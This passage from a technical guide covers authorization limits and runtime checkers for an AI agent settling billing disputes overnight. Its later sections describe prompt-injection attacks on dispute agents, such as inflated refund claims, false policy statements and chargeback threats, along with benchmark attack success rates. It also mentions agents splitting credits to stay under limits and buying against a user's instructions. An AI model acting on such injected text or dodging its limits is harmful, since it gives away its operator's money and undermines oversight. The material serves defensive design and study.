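A scope such as "billing-cases-write" sets no dollar limit, so it permits a $34,000 credit as well as a $34 one. A limit on the account would block the larger credit, but the agent's own account may not have one.

It is easier to write the limits down as data, in a mandate that Maria approves before she goes home, than to invent narrower scopes such as "billing-credit-under-400". The company could create such scopes, because a scope is only text and can have any meaning that the authorization server and the billing system both recognize. But every new amount, and every combination of amount and type of credit, would need its own label in both systems. A fixed label also can't keep a running total.

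### Maria's mandate for one night

Suppose Maria approves these limits at 17:00:

| Term | Limit | If a credit crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of credit | Duplicate charges only | Refuse |
| Amount without asking | $400 per dispute | Ask an approver |
| Maximum amount | $500 per dispute | Refuse |
| Total for the night | $2,000 | Refuse |
| Expiry | 07:00 | Refuse |

The last column uses Yossif's distinction between hard and escalating limits. Crossing a hard limit means refusal, while crossing an escalating limit passes the decision from the agent to a person. Maria's mandate has one escalating limit, at $400, and the rest are hard.

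Four disputes that arrive that night would turn out as follows:

| Dispute | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $340 duplicate charge | Settled | Within every limit |
| $450 duplicate charge | Escalated | Above $400 but no more than $500 |
| $620 duplicate charge | Refused | Above $500 |
| $120 goodwill credit | Refused | Not a duplicate charge |

A refusal stops only the agent, so the dispute stays open and someone can deal with it in the morning. In the $620 case, that person can't be Maria, because her own limit is $500.

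The goodwill credit is the smallest of the four, and Maria has the authority to issue it, so a mandate that limited only amounts would have allowed the agent to issue it too. She has a good reason to decide on such credits herself, because the case for one rests largely on what the customer writes, whereas the company's records show whether it charged someone twice.

The limits apply to each dispute, not each credit, because an agent could otherwise split a credit to stay under them. For example, it could settle the $620 dispute with two $310 credits, each below the $400 limit. The nightly limit of $2,000 covers all disputes together. After five credits of $340, the agent has issued $1,700, so a sixth would bring the total to $2,040 and be refused. The mandate should also specify whether credits that an approver allows count toward the $2,000. Whatever checks each credit at action time should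 keep the total accurate.

### Six requirements for a mandate

Yossif's draft from July 2026 lists what any design for mandates would have to achieve. In plain words, the six requirements are:

1. Cryptography ties all the details of the action to the limits that the person signed, so nobody can change either one unnoticed.
2. Someone other than the agent can work out whether the action is within the limits, without asking the agent, and anyone who checks gets the same answer.
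3. If the action breaks a hard limit, or the check can't confirm that it is allowed, the answer is no.
4. An outsider can verify the decision from the evidence and the mandate alone, without trusting the system that carried out the action.
5. The method works with any agent software, any network connection and any data format.
6. The method can send some actions to a person without sending all of them.

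The first five are mandatory in Yossif's list, and the sixth is a recommendation.

The second requirement is the hardest for Maria's mandate to meet. A request for a $340 credit includes the amount, but whether the charge was a duplicate depends on two earlier entries in the customer's account. The checker has to look at those two charges itself, because if it accepts the agent's "duplicate" label, it is relying on the agent.

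The nightly total complicates Yossif's requirement that the same action under the same mandate get the same answer everywhere. A $340 credit that is allowed at 02:10 may push the agent over the total at 04:00, so two checkers can agree only if both know what the agent has already spent.

Yossif also warns that an attacker could forge a mandate, substitute another, widen the limits after Maria signs, or reuse an old mandate for something she no longer wants. The 07:00 expiry addresses reuse, because last night's mandate is no longer valid tonight. Preventing the other attacks depends on protecting the signature and the stored copy. Yossif thinks a design that only appears to tie actions to limits is more dangerous than a gap everyone knows about.

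The draft expires on January 23, 2027, and nobody has to follow it, but it is a useful checklist for judging existing designs.

### Putting the amount in the token

OAuth already has a published extension that can tell $34 from $34,000. Rich Authorization Requests lets a program ask for permission with structured data. The program sends a list called `authorization_details`, and each entry has a type and whatever fields that type defines. For Maria's credits, an entry could look like this:

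```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "billing_credit",
  "actions": ["issue"],
  "reason": "duplicate_charge",
  "max_amount": { "amount": "400.00", "currency": "USD" }
}]
```

The authorization server can show Maria these details when requesting her consent and then copy them into the access token. At 02:10 the billing system compares the $340 credit with the $400 limit and accepts it. The company has to define the "billing_credit" type itself, and both systems need code to handle it.

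This fixes the amount, but McGuinness (2026) argues in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* that the entry describes what the agent may do without recording the task it is for, and that it has no lifecycle of its own. The agent may use dozens of short-lived tokens in a night, each with its own ID, and nothing in OAuth identifies them all as belonging to tonight's disputes. Maria therefore has no single authorization for the task that she can approve in the afternoon or cancel at midnight.

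### Approving a whole task

McGuinness proposes a lasting record of the approved task, called a mission. For the overnight disputes, it would work like this:

1. **Stated task.** In the afternoon, the agent's software sends the authorization server a goal ("settle tonight's duplicate charges"), the systems it needs, any limits in words, and an expiry time of 07:00. It sends this straight to the server, not through Maria's browser. The server treats it as an untrusted proposal.
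2. **Derived authority.** The server applies the company's policy and turns the proposal into entries of the kind shown above.
3. **Human approval.** The server authenticates Maria and shows her those entries. A screen that displays only the goal doesn't comply with the draft.
4. **Integrity hashes.** The server calculates one hash of the approved task and another of the approved authority. If someone later changes $400 to $4,000 in the stored record, the second hash no longer matches.
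5. **Tokens for the mission.** Every access token contains the permitted entries (or a narrower set), the mission's ID and the hash of the full authority. The billing system must refuse a request if the relevant entry contains a limit it can't enforce.
6. **Revocation.** Maria, the approver or an administrator can cancel the mission without holding any of its tokens. The server then issues no more tokens for it, and it also stops at 07:00.

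For open-ended tasks, McGuinness recommends that the server set conditions every case must meet, such as a maximum amount, instead of trying to list the cases. This suits overnight work because nobody knows at 17:00 which customers will complain by 02:00.

Like other OAuth tokens, the ones the server has already issued keep working until they expire, which takes five minutes in McGuinness's examples. If that delay is too long for a billing system, the system can check the mission's state with the authorization server each time it receives a token, provided the server supports this.

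The fifth step depends on the billing system. An older system that reads only the scope will ignore the amount, just as it would ignore the agent's name. McGuinness proposes sending requests to such a system through software that enforces the limits, which could be the gateway described earlier.

### What a mission leaves out

Even with a modern billing system, a mission would reproduce only part of Maria's mandate. A mission has no escalating limits, and its authority can't grow after approval. If the maximum is $400, a $450 credit needs a new approval, usually through a new mission. McGuinness leaves pausing for a human decision to future work.

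The maximum also applies to each action separately, so it would not stop the agent from splitting the $620 dispute into two credits of $310. The main draft has no cumulative budget. The server can cap how many times it issues tokens for a mission, but that doesn't cap the credits, since an agent can use one five-minute token many times. An experimental companion draft adds running totals and the metering they need.

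Most importantly, McGuinness excludes any judgment about whether an action serves the task. Suppose the agent credits $340 to a customer whom the company charged correctly. The credit goes through because the mission is active and the amount is within the maximum. A $120 goodwill credit also goes through if the word "duplicate" appears only in the stated goal.

McGuinness assumes that a malicious message can mislead an agent and doesn't try to prevent this. The server fixes the agent's authority at approval time, so nothing a customer writes at night can raise the $400 maximum, but the customer can still persuade the agent to misuse the authority it has. McGuinness calls this kind of control "necessary but not sufficient" and leaves checks on individual actions to a separate layer. In the draft, a mission alone is enough for low-risk work with narrow authority and short-lived tokens. Overnight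 credits don't fit that description well as long as the agent can issue any number of them.

A mission also doesn't meet Yossif's fourth requirement, because Maria doesn't sign anything herself. The authorization server records that she agreed, and an outsider who wants to confirm her agreement has to trust that server.

The draft is an individual proposal from July 2026, and it expires on January 7, 2027 unless McGuinness renews it. A company could build the same sequence into its own systems now, but it shouldn't expect a billing vendor to support it yet.

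### Mandates for absent shoppers

The payments industry has worked on a similar problem for shoppers who use agents to buy things. Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and has given it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. Version 0.2, released on April 28, 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, added payments made while the buyer is absent. Google's example is an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale.

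AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes how the protocol splits the buyer's authorization into two documents. The buyer first approves an open mandate, which contains limits and identifies the agent's cryptographic key. When the agent finds something to buy, it fills in a closed mandate with the exact purchase and signs it with that key. The companies handling the sale compare the closed mandate with the open one and return signed receipts. They must treat any limit they don't recognize as violated.

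AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* prohibits using a language model in the screen where the buyer gives consent and requires every check to run in deterministic code. The same rule would be sensible for Maria's mandate, because otherwise the agent could influence the approval of its own limits.

In AP2's *Payment Mandate*, a buyer can restrict the recipients, the payment methods, the dates, the amount of each payment, the number of payments and the total budget. To enforce the budget, a checker adds up what the agent has already spent and refuses any payment that would take the total over budget.

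Mastercard developed a related design, Verifiable Intent, with Google and has also contributed it to the FIDO Alliance. According to Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, AP2 standardizes how the parties define and communicate consent, and Verifiable Intent standardizes how they prove it afterwards.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) uses three signed layers when the buyer is absent. The first is a credential that a card provider issues to the buyer, which lasts about a year. The buyer uses the key named in that credential to sign the second layer, which sets limits on the purchase, such as a racket and some balls for under $300 from a particular shop. This layer lasts between 24 hours and 30 days and names the agent's key. The agent signs the third layer, which contains the final purchase and lasts about five minutes. Anyone with the right parts of this chain can trace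 the purchase back to the buyer's limits. This comes much closer to Yossif's fourth requirement than a mission does.

Here is how Maria's terms would fit into a mission and an AP2 payment mandate:

| Maria's term | McGuinness's mission | AP2 payment mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate charges only | The company must define this limit | The company must define this limit |
| Ask an approver above $400 | No | No |
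| Refuse above $500 | Yes, for each credit | Yes, for each payment |
| $2,000 for the night | Only with the experimental companion | Yes |
| Expires at 07:00 | Yes | Yes |

Both designs have a single maximum for each action, so the company would have to choose between Maria's two amounts. The $450 duplicate fails if the maximum is $400 and goes through without review if it is $500.

### Why a billing credit is different from a purchase

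The budget, the two-part mandate and the agent's own key would be useful for overnight credits. Other parts of the payment designs require a shop.

In AP2, the shop signs a description of the order with its prices, and the closed mandate includes a hash of that description. The agent can't invent the price because another company has vouched for it. The claim that Maria's employer owes a customer $340 comes from the customer, who benefits from it, and no outside party vouches for it. The closest substitute would be to require the agent to attach a signed statement from the billing system that lists both charges.

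A list of approved recipients, such as a shopper's three trusted shops, wouldn't work here either, because Maria can't know in advance which customers will complain overnight. She could instead require every credit to go back to the account that paid the duplicate charge. AP2 doesn't include this limit, but it lets others define new limits if they specify each limit's fields and how to check it.

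The shopper is also spending her own money, so her consent largely settles whether the purchase was allowed. Maria is spending her employer's money, so even if she consents, whether she may delegate that power to an agent at all depends on company policy and the law.

Finally, banks and card networks already check payments, so they can enforce a payment mandate. For credits, the billing system would have to do this check, or the company would have to put a checker in front of it.

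Neither payment design is finished. AP2 is at version 0.2, and Verifiable Intent is a 0.1 draft. Mastercard has said it will build Verifiable Intent into its Agent Pay service, and the FIDO Alliance is using both designs as starting points for a standard. Maria's employer could borrow ideas from them, but adopting either in full for billing credits would be a lot of work for little benefit.

### From an instruction to a set of limits

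If a colleague were covering for her, Maria would probably say, "Sort out the double charges tonight, and check with someone about the big ones." Every part of that instruction is open to interpretation, and a person or a program has to turn it into limits written as data fields before a checker can use it.

Two charges of $340 on the same day may be a mistake, or the customer may have bought two of the same thing. A bank may also show a pending payment next to the completed one until the pending one disappears by itself, so a credit would refund money that never left the account. "Big" could mean $400 or $200. "Tonight" could end at 07:00 or when Maria next logs in.

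The technical designs mostly do not address this problem. In AP2, the agent works out what the user wants by a method the specification does not define. McGuinness likewise does not specify how the software arrives at the stated task.

McGuinness does describe two ways for the server to take the next step, turning the task into authority. The agent's software can propose exact entries, which the server may only narrow. The same proposal under the same version of the policy then always gives the same result. Or the server can generate the entries from free text, perhaps with a language model, and the result may then differ between attempts. McGuinness calls the second method the "most semantically fraught option" and recommends narrowing wherever different companies' systems have to work together.

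An example in McGuinness's draft shows how part of an instruction can get lost. An agent is told to reconcile invoices and post adjustments "under $500". The resulting entry has a maximum of $500.00, which would also allow an adjustment of exactly $500, though a one-cent difference hardly matters. The task also includes a success criterion that each adjustment should reference a source invoice. The draft forbids the server from using success criteria to set authority, so the token would allow an adjustment that references no invoice.

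Someone who read the whole task on the approval screen could easily believe that the invoice rule was binding. To prevent this, McGuinness requires the server to show the derived authority separately from the client's text and recommends that it make clear which limits will be enforced.

Verifiable Intent has a milder form of the same weakness. Its checkers can enforce amounts and merchants, but Mastercard treats details such as brand, color and size as information only, so an agent that buys the wrong color at the right price passes the check. In Maria's mandate, "duplicate" could easily become one of these unenforced details.

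A checker that confused cents and dollars would misread even a numeric limit by a factor of 100. AP2 defines the maximum for a single payment in whole cents, so Maria's $400 would be 40000, yet one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. Its example budget is 1000.00, apparently in dollars.

In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) considers a shopper who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop accepts the order because the agent has a valid token from weeks earlier, and the instruction not to buy never leaves the agent provider's systems. Luitel proposes that the provider convert the request into limits, show them to the user before the agent starts, and keep the user's original words. An investigator could then compare the limits with those words to see whether the conversion was wrong.

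Keeping Maria's own sentence alongside her mandate would take almost no effort. Asking her to approve the converted limits is also right, but it offers less protection than it seems to, because she can spot a wrong number on the screen much more easily than a missing rule, especially at the end of a shift.

For routine work, the company doesn't have to convert free text every afternoon. Someone who knows billing can define a duplicate once, for example as two completed charges for the same amount on the same invoice. Maria then fills in a form with the amounts, the nightly total and the expiry time. McGuinness mentions shared industry templates for common tasks as possible future work, but a single company can write its own now.

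### Narrow limits and broad ones

A fixed script could apply a definition that clear almost as well as an agent could. An agent limited to exact duplicates can't settle the harder disputes that were the reason for using one.

Maria could broaden the mandate to cover promised discounts. The agent would then have to decide whether anyone had promised one, based on emails and the customer's account of a telephone call. If she allowed "any reasonable credit", the agent would have to decide nearly everything, and a customer could get an undeserved credit by writing a convincing complaint. The hard limits would still apply, so with a $2,000 total the agent could give away no more than $2,000 in a night. This makes the total the most valuable limit in a broad mandate.

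Narrowing the mandate also causes problems. If Maria lowered the amount the agent may credit without asking from $400 to $100, the $340 duplicate would go to an approver at 02:10, who would have to wake up or leave the customer waiting. A few such requests are manageable. With 30 a night, the approver will probably start agreeing without reading them, and the requests will then delay customers without protecting the company. According to Yossif, if the boundary is too generous, only the hard limits protect anyone, and if it is too strict, a person ends up approving every action.

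Some companies don't let the agent make the final decision. Coupa, which sells purchasing and payment software, has an agent that groups approved invoices into batches for payment, but a person or another system has to release the money. Coupa says the agent prepared 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks, according to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*.

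Maria's employer could do the same. The agent would prepare the credits overnight, and Maria would release them at 09:00. The customer with the $340 double charge would wait about seven hours longer, which would be a minor inconvenience for most people. A mandate is worth setting up only if that delay matters or Maria would have too many credits to review in the morning.

If the company does want credits issued overnight, it can test the limits before relying on them. It could apply the proposed mandate to last month's disputes and count how many the agent would have settled, escalated and refused. Any credit the mandate would have allowed but Maria refused deserves a close look. The limits can also differ by type of dispute. The agent might settle duplicates up to $400 by itself but ask about every missing discount until Maria has seen enough of its decisions to trust it with more.

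## Checking each settlement before it takes effect

A mandate is only a record, so at 02:10 some program has to compare the $340 credit with it and stop the credit if it doesn't fit. The company should put that program, the checker, between the agent and the billing system so that the agent can't bypass it. The checker also has to look for relevant changes between 17:00 and 02:10. Maria may have lost her billing rights, or a colleague on a late shift may already have settled the dispute.

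### Four conditions for the credit

A credit should go through only if Maria's current rights, the agent's own rights, the mandate and the state of the case all allow it.

| Condition | What the checker looks up at 02:10 | Where it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's current rights | Whether she still works in billing, and her limit | Staff directory and billing system |
| The agent's own rights | Whether this agent may still issue credits | The directory that holds the agent's account |
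| The mandate | Type of credit, amount, nightly total and expiry | The system that stores mandates, and a running total |
| The state of the case | Whether the dispute is open, both charges went through, and nobody has credited the customer yet | Billing system |

The $340 credit meets all four. But if Maria's manager had cut her limit to $300 at 18:00, the credit would fail, even though the mandate allows $400. It would also fail if a colleague had credited the customer at 01:30, because the state of the case would have changed.

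Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to company payments in *Provable Authority*. Their protocol tests ten conditions at the moment of payment. They are executives of ChainIT, which sells identity and payment software. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) of Huawei propose that the authorization system check every action against both the agent's own identity and the authority it currently holds from a person.

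The checker needs to verify Maria's current rights even if the agent has its own account, because she approved the mandate and shouldn't be able to pass on a power she no longer has. If her manager approved it, the checker needs to verify the manager's current rights too.

The most detailed public description of such a checker is an individual internet draft that expires in March 2027. Saha (2026), in *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)*, separates the service that decides from the program that acts. The gateway described earlier could be the program that acts, and a credit would then go through five steps:

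1. The agent gives the gateway a case number and an amount.
2. The gateway sends them to the decision service.
3. The decision service looks up the four conditions, sets aside $340 of the nightly total, stores a record of its decision and returns a permit.
4. The gateway issues the credit.
5. The gateway reports the result to the decision service.

The service stores its record before it returns the permit. If the gateway crashes halfway through, someone can find a permit without a result and look into it.

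### Why the agent must not supply the verdict

The agent could send the checker a message such as "duplicate confirmed, supervisor has approved". If the checker relied on it, a customer who misled the agent would also mislead the checker. Saha's protocol lets a request carry a written reason, but the decision service may only file it for later review, under the rule that "the initiator must gain nothing by saying the right words".

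The agent can still help by pointing to evidence. It might give the numbers of the two charges, and the checker would then read those charges in the billing system.

The OpenID Foundation is drafting a common format for putting such questions to a decision service. In an example from its *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, the gateway takes the person's identity from the access token, the action from the name of the tool the agent called, and the customer's number from the details of the call. The authorization server confirms the identity, but the agent wrote the details of the call. A common format saves programmers work, but it doesn't make the information supplied by the agent more reliable.

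For duplicate charges, the agent doesn't need to supply the amount. The billing system has the second charge on record, so the gateway can credit exactly that sum.

The checker also has to cover every way of giving a customer money. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a research survey, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that a restriction can get lost between components even when each one applies its own rules correctly. For example, if the billing system has a "waive charge" button as well as a "credit" button, an agent that can press "waive charge" could take $340 off a bill without changing the nightly total.

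### Two workers and one nightly total

Suppose the company runs two copies of the agent, called workers, to settle disputes faster. The agent has already issued $1,800 of the $2,000 in credits it is allowed for the night. Both workers then request a $150 credit at almost the same time, for different customers.

| Step | Worker A | Worker B | Total issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads $1,800 | | $1,800 |
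| 2 | | Reads $1,800 | $1,800 |
| 3 | Gets $1,950 and passes | Gets $1,950 and passes | $1,800 |
| 4 | Issues $150 | | $1,950 |
| 5 | | Issues $150 | $2,100 |

Both workers did the sum correctly, but each left out the other's credit. More workers make the problem worse. Ten workers that all read $1,800 could take the total to $3,300.

The checker can prevent this by reserving the amount in the same step in which it tests the limit:

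```
if issued + reserved + requested <= 2000:
    reserved = reserved + requested
else:
    refuse
```

The database has to run these lines as one indivisible step, so that no other request can read the total between the test and the update. Worker A's request brings the total to $1,950, and the checker reserves $150. Worker B's request would then bring the total to $2,100, counting A's reservation, so the checker refuses it and B's customer has to wait until morning.

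In a similar example from Blackburn and colleagues, two $4,000 payments arrive together when only $5,000 of a monthly budget remains, and only one gets a reservation. Saha extends the rule to actions that draw on several budgets. The decision service must check every budget before it reserves from any of them, so that a refusal leaves all the totals unchanged. If the company runs several copies of the service for reliability, they must share one set of totals. Otherwise, two copies could each approve a payment against the same remaining money.

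Reserved money stays tied up if a result never arrives. An agent that kept requesting permits and never used them could reserve the whole $2,000. Saha therefore sets a deadline on each permit. If the gateway hasn't reported a result by then, the decision service records that the permit has expired and releases the money.

Releasing the reservation seems wrong for credits. The gateway may have issued the $150 and crashed before reporting it, and the release would then let the agent go over the limit. Zhou and Zhang describe both this risk and the opposite one, that holding an unresolved reservation forever could block useful work. In Maria's case the mandate expires at 07:00, so the company can keep any doubtful reservation until then and let someone sort it out in the morning.

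### Preventing a second credit for the same charge

A nightly total doesn't stop the agent from paying the same customer twice. If a retry turned the $340 credit into $680, the total could still be far below $2,000.

The usual protection is a duplicate-request key, an identifier that stays the same each time a program retries an operation. The billing system stores the key with the credit. If another request arrives with that key, the system returns the earlier result and doesn't issue another credit.

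Saha separates three guarantees that people tend to confuse: a permit covers only one attempt, each request gets only one recorded decision, and the credit happens only once. The decision service can enforce the first two by itself, but not the third, because the credit happens in the billing system. If the billing system doesn't support duplicate-request keys and the gateway can't tell whether the credit went through, the gateway must report the result as unknown and not try again.

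Agents make retries harder to recognize. After a timeout, an ordinary program repeats the same request with the same key, but Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may change its plan. It might split the $340 into two credits of $170 or switch to another tool, and the new requests would have new keys. Saha suggests deriving the key from the permit, but a new request gets a new permit and therefore a new key. The company could instead derive the key from the dispute and the duplicated charge. Any second attempt to refund that charge would then produce the same key, however the agent made the request.

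Approvals need similar protection. If a person's approval for the $450 duplicate were reusable, two workers could each use it to issue $450. Saha requires the decision service to mark an approval as used and run all the checks again before the credit goes ahead, since something may have changed while the agent was waiting. Blackburn and colleagues also tie the approval to a hash of the exact payment, so it doesn't cover a different amount or recipient. After a final check, their system issues a credential that works once, only for that payment, and lasts from seconds to minutes.

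### If Maria loses her authority at 01:00

Suppose Maria moves to marketing, or the company dismisses her, and her billing rights end at 01:00. The company wants the agent to stop issuing credits on her authority. How soon it stops depends on how the change reaches the billing system and the checker. The table assumes that the staff directory and the authorization server both record the change at 01:00, and that the agent got its last access token in Maria's name at 00:59.

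| How the company checks her authority | Last time a new credit could pass |
|---|---|
| One-hour access token, no other check | 01:59 |
| Five-minute access token, no other check | 01:04 |
| Stored copy of her status, up to ten minutes old | 01:10 |
| Live check for every credit | 01:00 |

The token's lifetime limits the delay because the authorization server will not issue another token. The $340 credit at 02:10 fails in all four cases, but it passes in all four if nobody enters the change until 09:00, because even a live check only reads what the directory contains.

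If the agent uses its own account, its tokens don't depend on Maria's job, so only the check on her rights will stop the credit. McGuinness's missions have a similar gap. A mission ends when it expires or someone cancels it, so the company would have to connect its staff directory to the cancellation.

McGuinness's live check on a mission uses token introspection, a standard OAuth feature. The authorization server reports the token as active only if the token and the mission are both valid. If someone has canceled the mission, the reply includes that reason, so the billing system can tell a canceled mission from a faulty token.

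Live checks reduce reliability somewhat. If the checker depends on four services that each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all four will work at the same time only about 99.6% of the time. The checker would be unavailable for almost three hours a month, compared with about 45 minutes if it depended on one service.

The company has to decide in advance what the gateway does during an outage. Saha recommends that it do nothing, except that it may use a stored list of permissions for low-risk actions that need no budget or approval. Credits count toward a budget, so they would have to wait, which is the right choice here because a customer owed $340 can wait until morning.

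Blackburn and colleagues propose a compromise. The checker may use a stored copy of someone's status if its age is below two limits, one for the risk of the payment and one from the company's policy:

age of status ≤ min(risk limit, policy limit)

A small, reversible payment to a known recipient can rely on an older stored copy, while a large payment to a new recipient needs a live check. The paper doesn't suggest values for the limits. A few minutes would be reasonable for Maria's credits, and the company could make a live check whenever the stored copy is older than that.

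None of these methods recalls a credit that the gateway has already submitted. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's access doesn't cancel a request it has already sent, and that only the receiving system can cancel it. A credit submitted at 00:59:59 may therefore appear at 01:00:02. Saha's deadline on each permit limits only the delay between the decision and the gateway's attempt.

### What the check can't catch

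The check works well when the company's records contain the answer. If a customer falsely reports a double charge, the checker finds only one charge and refuses the settlement. But two genuine purchases of the same item can still pass as a duplicate charge.

Disputes about promises are harder to check. Suppose Maria broadens her mandate to cover missing discounts of up to $100. A customer writes that one of Maria's colleagues promised $90 off by telephone, and no recording exists. Maria's rights, the agent's rights and the mandate all allow the credit. The dispute is open and nothing in the billing system contradicts the customer, so the checker will allow the $90 whether or not the customer is telling the truth.

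*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of false text. The first is prompt injection, in which someone tries to influence a decision that isn't theirs to make, even if the text contains no instruction. In the paper's example, a buyer submits evidence claiming a refund of $1,074.99, although the order record authorizes only $899.99. This is prompt injection because the order record determines the amount and the buyer has no authority over it. The second is misinformation, a lie about something the agent was supposed to learn from the buyer, such as the reason for a return. Detecting it usually takes independent evidence.

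The telephone promise is close to misinformation because the customer is the only available source for it. A better filter for malicious instructions wouldn't help. The company could require a note from the colleague, or leave such claims to Maria.

Injection can also lead to a credit that breaks no rule. If the agent's mandate is broad, a sentence hidden in the complaint might lead it to treat a weak claim as a strong one. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't stop an authorized person from being deceived about whether an invoice is legitimate, and an agent is at least as easy to deceive.

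Low limits at least keep these losses small. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which tests how seven models handle complaints, sets a goodwill limit of $200 per case to approximate what frontline staff may give away. Maria's employer might reasonably start with a lower limit for claims it can't verify.

It also helps to pay in a form the company can take back. A credit against next month's bill is easier to reverse than money sent to a bank account. Saha warns against calling an action reversible if undoing it depends on someone the company doesn't control.

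### How often injected text misleads agents

Zhang and colleagues at Amazon measured how often false text changes an agent's decision. They built 90 cases in three simulated workplaces, including a marketplace where the agent resolves disputes between buyers and sellers. In each case, the agent has a legitimate task and has to read something the attacker wrote. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

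Each case has up to six kinds of attack with the same goal. To inflate the refund, the attacker tells the agent to pay $1,074.99 in one version, claims in another that company policy adds a $175 repair cost, and warns in a third that a smaller refund will trigger a chargeback. In the others, the attacker misstates what the system can process, what the displayed price means or what amount is already authorized.

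Without a defense, 17.0% of the attacks succeeded. A defense that detects and removes suspicious text cut the success rate of direct demands to 2.4%. It worked less well on false statements about what a displayed value meant (9.5%) and about the current facts (12.1%). A defense that checks the agent's tool calls against a policy only reduced the overall rate to 15.4%, because the agent used the right tool but with the wrong amount or other details.

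This is good evidence for having the checker look up the amount itself. By design, each case includes a record, a procedure or an explicit instruction that settles the disputed point. In 52 of the 90 cases, the harm appears in a structured field such as an amount, which a program could in principle compare with the right value. In the other 38, it appears in free text, such as an email, which is much harder to check. The study doesn't measure how agents handle claims that have no record, like the telephone promise.

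The five models were already behind the best available when the study appeared in November 2026, but newer models aren't reliably safer. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average across its models. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4, but 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

A low rate can also mean that the attacker didn't try very hard. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed injections and then with an attacker who could revise the text, making up to 64 attempts per task. These are the success rates for four of the models:

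| Model | Fixed text | Revised text | Revised, to change an answer | Revised, to change data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |

The last column is closest to Maria's case because issuing a credit changes data. Even in the best result there, a persistent attacker succeeded on about one task in 13. An ordinary customer won't get 64 attempts at one dispute, and the company should notice anyone who tries. But attacks succeeded against all seven agents on 284 of the tasks, so a fraudster might be able to develop a message elsewhere and send it only once.

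Before the first night, Maria's employer should run its own test with realistic complaints. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a good model, a support ticket in which the customer writes that someone on the staff promised a full refund plus a discount. The agent is asked only to write a short status update, so the test shows whether it repeats the claim as fact.

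### Following the written procedure

An agent can reach the right result and still break the rules. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits, and scored the result and the procedure separately. In one task, a bank customer disputes a transaction, and the agent has to tell the customer that the bank needs written confirmation and where to send it. An agent that files the dispute correctly but omits this notice passes on the result but fails on the procedure.

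The agents reached the right result in 69.3% of the 840 runs, but they did so while following the procedure in only 13.8% of runs. About four out of five successful runs therefore included at least one procedural failure.

The second figure is alarming, though the grading was strict. A run failed if it failed any item, however minor, and a language model graded the items that depended on wording. Yu and colleagues say that a failure in their test doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. A billing department with a short procedure would probably see better results.

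The agents failed this often even though they couldn't submit anything themselves in the test's standard setup. They prepared a draft, and separate software submitted it only after the simulated customer had confirmed the important fields. This arrangement, which is similar to the gateway, enforced the confirmation but didn't make the agents give the required notices.

Maria's employer can add some of these duties to the state of the case. If a customer must receive a notice before a credit, the checker can refuse the credit unless it finds a record that the company sent the notice. The checker can't easily tell whether the agent made a promise the company won't keep, so someone should read a sample of the agent's messages.

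### What the proposed systems have shown

*Provable Authority* is the most complete of the designs for checking an agent's actions, but Blackburn and colleagues report no measurements. They also assume that the official records are correct and that nobody has broken into ChainIT's systems. The design is useful as a list of things to check, but a buyer would need evidence that the product works.

Saha has working software, with tests of the protocol's main rules. A decision and its report take about half a millisecond on one machine, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to read a complaint. Saha also discloses faults. One of five sample connections reports an action when it gets the permit, before the action has happened. The main program also rejects amounts written in the format that Saha's own example uses. That error blocks legitimate payments without letting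 bad ones through, but it shows how easily such a checker can go wrong.

Saha's protocol assumes that the gateway is honest and does exactly what it was permitted to do. It also assumes that the agent has no other route to the billing system. If someone leaves Maria's password in the agent's settings, the agent can sign in directly, and the decision service will not detect it.

Ibrahim and Li give mathematical proofs that their rules for agents fit on top of a company's existing permissions, and they report speed tests on large artificial sets of permissions. The proofs cover the rules as written, so they don't show that a company has written the right ones. The speed tests involved no agents or attackers.

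McGuinness left the checking of individual actions to a separate layer. *What Runtime Enforcement Adds* outlines such a layer, which would compare every consequential action with both the approved limits and the receiving system's current policy, and keep evidence of each decision. The layer is close to the four-part check, but it is still a design.

None of this work measures how many bad credits a checker would stop in a real billing department, but Maria's employer can at least test whether its own checker works. After issuing $1,800 in credits in a test system, it can send ten $150 requests at once and confirm that exactly one passes. It can remove a test employee's billing rights during a run and time how long credits continue. It can also shut down the gateway just after the gateway submits a $340 credit, restart it, and check whether the customer receives the credit once or twice.

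## Getting a decision when the employee is away

At 02:40, while Maria is asleep, the agent reaches the $450 double charge. The checker finds both charges and confirms that nobody has credited the customer. Maria lets the agent credit up to $400 without asking, so a person has to decide whether to credit this one.

While a request waits for an answer, the gateway marks the credit as pending and the agent moves on to the next dispute. The checker shouldn't reserve the $450 from the nightly total until an approval arrives, when it has to repeat its checks anyway. If it reserved the money earlier, four unanswered requests of that size would tie up $1,800 of the $2,000, and the next $340 duplicate would fail even if the agent had issued nothing all night.

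### Reaching a person on another device

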